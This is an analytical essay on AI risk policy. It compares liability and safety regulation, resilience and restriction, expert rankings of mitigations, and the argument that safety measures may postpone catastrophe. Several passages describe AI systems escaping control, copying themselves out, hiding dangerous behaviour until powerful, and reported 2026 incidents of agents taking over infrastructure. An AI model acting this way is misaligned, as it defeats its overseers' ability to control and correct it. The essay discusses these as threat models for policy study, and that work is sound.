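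Liability works well when a company knows more than officials do about the danger and the cost of avoiding it. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm that occurred, and the company decides which precautions are worth paying for. A regulator has to decide this in advance for every company.

Safety rules work better than liability if the company couldn't pay for the harm or would probably never face a lawsuit. Victims may not realise that anyone has harmed them, or may not be able to find out who did. Liability is often cheaper to run, because courts act only after an accident. For example, inspecting 1,000 companies at $20,000 each costs $20 million a year, while two lawsuits at $1 million each cost $2 million. But if a single accident harms a million people, a safety rule may be much cheaper than a million claims.

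Shavell concluded that the law broadly follows this pattern and that this is sensible. Liability deals with most ordinary accidents, while governments directly regulate activities that seriously endanger health or the environment.

A society can also use both liability and regulation. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that neither is always better and that combining them is generally an advantage. Regulators lack information, and companies sometimes escape paying damages, so each system makes up for some of the other's failures.

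Suppose two companies run AI agents. An accident at company A would do $30 million of harm, and one at company B would do $400 million, but the regulator can't tell which company is which. Each company can spend nothing, $1 million or $4 million a year on precautions, which leaves a yearly accident risk of 10%, 4% or 2%. Because many victims never sue, a company pays on average for only half of the harm it does.

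| Rule | A spends | B spends | Precautions plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | 0 | $4 million | $15.0 million |
| Compulsory spending of $4 million, no liability | $4 million | $4 million | $16.6 million |
| Compulsory spending of $1 million, with liability | $1 million | $4 million | $14.2 million |

Under liability alone, A does nothing because it expects to pay $1.5 million in damages, whereas taking the $1 million precaution would bring its total cost to $1.6 million. A low compulsory minimum corrects this, and the threat of lawsuits still leads B to do more than the minimum. Without liability, the regulator would have to demand $4 million from everyone, which is far too much for A.

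How well mitigation and liability protect people from AI systems also depends on whether the harm can be reversed and how soon someone notices it. Damages can replace lost money, but after a death they can only discourage future deaths. If victims discover the harm late, the logs may be gone and the company may be bankrupt.

### Three systems compared

| Factor | Customer-service chatbot | Hosted agent with access to company systems | Open-weight model with dangerous capabilities |
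|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows most about the risk | The company that runs it, from complaints and chat logs | The provider knows the model; the customer knows its own systems | The developer before publication; perhaps nobody afterwards, because people run copies privately |
| Whether the injurer can pay | Usually | Usually for one customer's loss; perhaps not for a fault that affects thousands at once | A criminal can't, and few developers could pay for mass deaths |
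| Whether it may escape suit | Often, because most losses are too small to sue over | Less often, if the logs survive | Very often, because users are hard to identify |
| Administrative cost | Low, if a small-claims court or consumer agency handles it | High for each dispute, because experts have to reconstruct what happened | One review per model before publication; a separate investigation of every attack afterwards |
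| Reversibility | Mostly reversible | Deleted data can often be restored; leaked data can't be made secret again | Publication and deaths are both irreversible |
| Speed of detection | Usually days | Seconds to months | Preparations for an attack may stay hidden until people are hurt |
| Where the weight should fall | Liability and refunds | Basic safety rules combined with liability | Prevention before publication; protection of likely targets afterwards |

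Air Canada's chatbot is the clearest case for relying on liability. In 2022, it wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that customers could apply for a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. When Moffatt asked for the money, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and awarded Moffatt about C$812. The harm was small, money could repair it, and the tribunal didn't have to know how the chatbot worked.

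Few people go to that much trouble over a small sum. If a chatbot overcharges 200,000 customers by $30 each and one in 50 demands the money back, the company repays $120,000 of the $6 million it took. A consumer agency that can order refunds for everyone would close most of this gap without approving chatbots in advance. Prevention would matter more if customers started asking the chatbot about medicines, or if lonely teenagers confided in it, because some of the harm would then be irreversible.

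For the agent, a regulator can require precautions that don't depend on understanding the model, such as narrow permissions, logs the agent can't alter, and backups that staff have practised restoring. Liability can then encourage the provider and the customer to use what only they know. If insurers could price the risk and companies could detect and undo most mistakes within minutes, the regulator could rely more on liability and less on required precautions.

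The balance would move the other way if many essential services used the same model. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming part of the core functioning of American critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. A hospital or water company may not be able to wait a day for its records, as a shop can, and damages paid two years later won't help the patients.

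Nearly every factor favours prevention for the open-weight model until the developer publishes it. Waiting is valuable before that point because publication can't be undone. If developers could reliably remove dangerous knowledge from a model, publication would need much less control. If an equally capable model is already public, however, withholding another one prevents little, and the money spent on prevention would do more good at hospitals and water companies.

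### When a capability has already spread

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect this to be the normal situation. They think AI will keep improving quickly and very capable models will remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence, of which alignment (getting models to act as people intend) is only one. They consider resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence and think it must become central.

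Two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, had introduced their general view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They make a fuller case for resilience in a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The essay compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have slowed by controlling enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent material, and its basic techniques are well known. According to the essay, publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones.

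To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would have to restrict both open-weight models and access to hosted ones. Even then, one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat all its controls. Resilience doesn't depend on a single barrier, because many organisations each protect something.

In their essay, Kapoor and Narayanan draw on the history of computer security. For years, fuzzers (crash-testing programs like those in Google's OSS-Fuzz project) have found software flaws at a scale no person could match. Although anyone could download them, fuzzers became mainly a tool for defenders, who had better access to the software they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier changes were painful and that teenagers brought down major shopping sites. They also accept that restricting access to advanced AI may help briefly.

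Someone who has obtained information from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to carry out a biological attack. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. These measures work whether the attacker learned from an open-weight model, a hosted one or a textbook.

Others oppose relying on restrictions. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that strict controls would fail and damage people's freedom. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* adds that focusing on keeping models from criminals gives a few companies more power and leaves computer systems unprotected. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) recommends defensive AI agents that watch for misuse and act before harm spreads.

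Part of the disagreement is about what counts as prevention. Repairing a flaw before a criminal finds it and refusing a suspicious DNA order both stop the harmful event, so they are prevention in the sense used here, even though Kapoor and Narayanan call them resilience. These measures act on the attacker's later steps instead of on the model. Someone can therefore accept that nobody can control a published model and still put prevention first.

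Restricting access and strengthening defences also help each other. If defenders repair 15% of the remaining flaws each month, the share left after t months is 0.85^t. Delaying access to a dangerous model by three months leaves 61% of the flaws unrepaired, and delaying it by a year leaves 14%. If defenders repair only 1% a month, a year's delay achieves little, because 89% of the flaws remain.

The main weakness of resilience is that it depends on many people acting. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at this kind of work, which needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more easily. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives an economic reason why too little of this work gets done: everyone benefits from a more robust society, but the burden falls only on those who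 fund it or slow down, so each waits for the others.

Resilience may be getting less neglected. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to resilience. The money can't help with recovery, such as repairing a hospital's computers, until it is spent.

### Losses that nobody recovers from

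Some losses are irreversible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that humanity can't deal with threats to its survival by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. Mitigation can barely reduce the expected loss from such an event, so the only effective approach is to make the event less likely.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) suggests that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life, so that a country's gains from AI depend on what is left after the losses they cause. A country can weigh gains against losses in this way for fraud, outages and even large cyberattacks, but not for an event it can't recover from. The argument for preventing such an event is strong even if its probability is small. A 0.1% yearly risk adds up to almost 5% over 50 years, and the benefits of the earlier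 years don't reduce it.

The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom the Knight First Amendment Institute essay replies, stresses that AI models acquire dangerous abilities that even their developers didn't expect. He thinks this justifies extraordinary government action, including restrictions on what companies may sell. Defenders can't prepare specifically for an attack nobody has imagined, but offline backups and spare hospital beds are useful against many unexpected attacks. Regulators also have trouble testing for abilities they haven't imagined.

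Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, doubt that society can absorb even the shocks it has already had. They argue that people find destructive uses of a technology more easily than constructive ones, and that institutions no longer adapt fast enough. Their examples include social media and junk food. The first claim is plausible, but a decline in societies' ability to adapt is harder to establish, and defenders did well in the case of fuzzers.

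The case for prevention is strongest for an AI system that escapes human control and can outwit the people defending against it. People can intervene at several stages of a pandemic, but such a system might find a way past all their defenses. Those who think it could exist soon will want restrictions even if these delay it by only a few months. Those who think it is distant or unlikely will worry more about the loss of freedom and innovation. Evidence about resilience can't settle that disagreement, because the two sides disagree about what AI will be able to do.

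It may also be too late to prevent a loss that must be prevented. Once the dangerous model is public, Bostrom's argument is a reason to have acted earlier and to be stricter with the next model. Harm from the published model has to be prevented in laboratories, DNA companies and computer networks.

### How experts ranked measures in 2024

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, November 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures. The experts rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and harmful bias. The percentages give the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks. The last column gives the main kind of protection each measure offers.

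| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work | Kind of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Post-incident mitigation, and prevention of the next incident |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Prevention |
| Independent audit of the model before release | 62–87% | Prevention |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | Prevention and post-incident mitigation |
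| Outside review of the company's testing | 63–83% | Prevention |
| Risk committees and similar internal bodies | 59–79% | Prevention |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51–78% | Prevention |
| Filtering of requests and answers | 51–84% | Prevention and harm reduction |

When the experts each picked a combination of ten measures, almost two-thirds included independent audits, more than chose any other measure. Several experts compared incident reporting with reporting in aviation and wanted it to cover near misses, though one warned of too much information.

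The experts could choose only from measures for AI developers, not compulsory insurance, a compensation fund or better-defended hospitals, so their answers do not show that they preferred prevention to mitigation. Uuk and colleagues also told them to assume that each measure was legally required, well carried out and supervised by a competent regulator. This removes most of the difficulties that Shavell's factors are used to weigh.

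Only a quarter of the 303 people approached took part, and six of those worked in industry. Their answers are opinions about models of the GPT-4o generation and predate the agent incidents of 2026, which were a much harder test of reporting and monitoring.

### The Armageddon argument

If disaster is bound to come eventually, safety measures might do more harm than good. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) illustrate this in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a probable death. They argue that safety measures for AI may similarly postpone a failure until the systems are more powerful.

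The argument has four premises:

| Premise | The climber | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Certain Failure | She will fall | A safety failure will occur |
| Getting Worse | The higher she is expected to be when she first falls, the worse the expected result | The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result |
| Comparison | With chalk, she is expected to be higher when she first falls | With safety measures, AI is expected to be more powerful when it first fails |
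| Common Decency | Don't do what you expect to make things worse | The same |

They define a failure of AI as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous. They offer the argument as a puzzle in which anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

Certain Failure is open to doubt because it depends on how quickly the risk falls. A constant risk of 1% a year leads to a failure sooner or later, with a 63% chance of at least one in a century. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance stays below 2% forever. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve this fast, because it depends on fallible people and equipment and because near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than destruction. These are reasons to expect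 failures, but they don't make one certain.

The Comparison premise fits some safety work well. Training a chatbot to be polite and follow instructions makes it easier to sell, and an industry that seems safe attracts more investment. The premise doesn't fit a rule that stops training when a model reaches a dangerous threshold, because such a rule keeps the system less powerful. The argument therefore doesn't rule out the most drastic form of prevention, and Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on some AI research among the argument's possible consequences.

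Mitigation challenges Getting Worse because it may make a more serious accident survivable, as a net might for a climber who falls from higher up. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safeguards fail too, and that repairing damage takes more precision than causing it, just as a ripple in a pond is easy to make but very hard to undo. Even if defences keep pace with AI systems on average, a brief lapse does more damage when the systems are more powerful.

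They add that mitigation could make the timing of failures less predictable, which is itself harmful if damage grows at an increasing rate over time. Suppose damage equals the square of the number of years before a failure. A failure in year 5 then causes 25 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to happen in year 2 or year 8, the average date is still year 5, but the average damage is (4 + 64) ÷ 2 = 34 units.

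All this is good reason not to trust mitigation alone against an unlimited danger, but mitigation that sometimes fails is still better than none. Cappelen and colleagues also accept that fixing handles to the rock might be a great idea, because handles make a climber's fall both less likely and less severe. Narrow permissions for an AI agent likewise make harm both less likely and less severe.

### Whether societies learn from small failures

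A common reply to the Armageddon argument is that people learn from small failures and so avoid large ones. This can help or hurt the argument, depending on what people do after a failure.

Suppose AI development goes on for ten years, and a failure in any of the last three would be unrecoverable. The chance of a failure is 50% a year without safety measures and 10% with them. If people carry on unchanged after every earlier failure, only the last three years matter, and the chance of an unrecoverable failure is 87.5% (1 − 0.5³) without safety measures and 27.1% (1 − 0.9³) with them. If the first failure ends AI development for good, an unrecoverable failure can happen only if the first seven years pass without a failure.

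| What people do after an early failure | Chance of an unrecoverable failure without safety measures | With safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on unchanged | 87.5% | 27.1% |
| Stop for good | 0.7% | 13.0% |

So the argument works in this example only if people learn a great deal. If they learn nothing, an early failure is just another disaster, and safety measures are clearly better. More generally, let F be the chance of a failure in the last three years, E the chance of at least one in the first seven, and s the chance that early failures persuade people to stop in time. The chance of an unrecoverable failure is then

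F × (1 − s × E)

The two policies are equally dangerous when s is about 0.83. Leaving out the safety measures is better only if early failures would stop AI development more than five times out of six.

Nothing in 2026 suggests a figure that high. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure, and its pause in September lasted about six days. Those incidents killed nobody, and an event with 10,000 deaths would surely provoke a much stronger reaction. Even then, all the important developers would have to stop. After the Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations, while China kept building new ones.

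Cappelen and colleagues consider another version of the reply, which holds that people learn more from a severe first failure than from a mild one. They answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. This answer fails if only a severe fall would persuade people to give up climbing, and they admit they have no decisive argument against someone who expects this. But a society that needs 10,000 deaths before it changes course runs a grave risk that the first such event will be too severe to recover from.

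People can also learn from near misses, as people in aviation have long done, with much less harm. If they learned as reliably from near misses as from real failures, safety measures would give the lower risk in the example for every value of s. This is a good reason to combine safety measures with honest reporting, so that people keep learning when there are fewer accidents. Compensation can reduce what people learn if it lets a company settle quietly and keep the cause secret.

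Learning from near misses also has limits. A system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take control gives no useful warning. Mengesha points out that as incidents become more severe and leave less time to respond, learning from experience may stop being feasible. Uncertainty also makes cooperation harder. In experiments modelled on climate change, players who didn't know where the catastrophic threshold lay contributed too little, although they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate.

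Mengesha proposes that a public authority collect crisis plans in advance from AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies. Each organization would describe what it would do in a given scenario, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, and which signal would make it act. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company might also deposit money that it would lose if the signal came and it did nothing.

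The deposit matters because a plan is easy to write, and companies have already shown in their safety frameworks that they like to keep a lot of discretion. The deposit would also have to be large, because a company that expects to lose $500 million by stopping won't stop to save a $10 million deposit.
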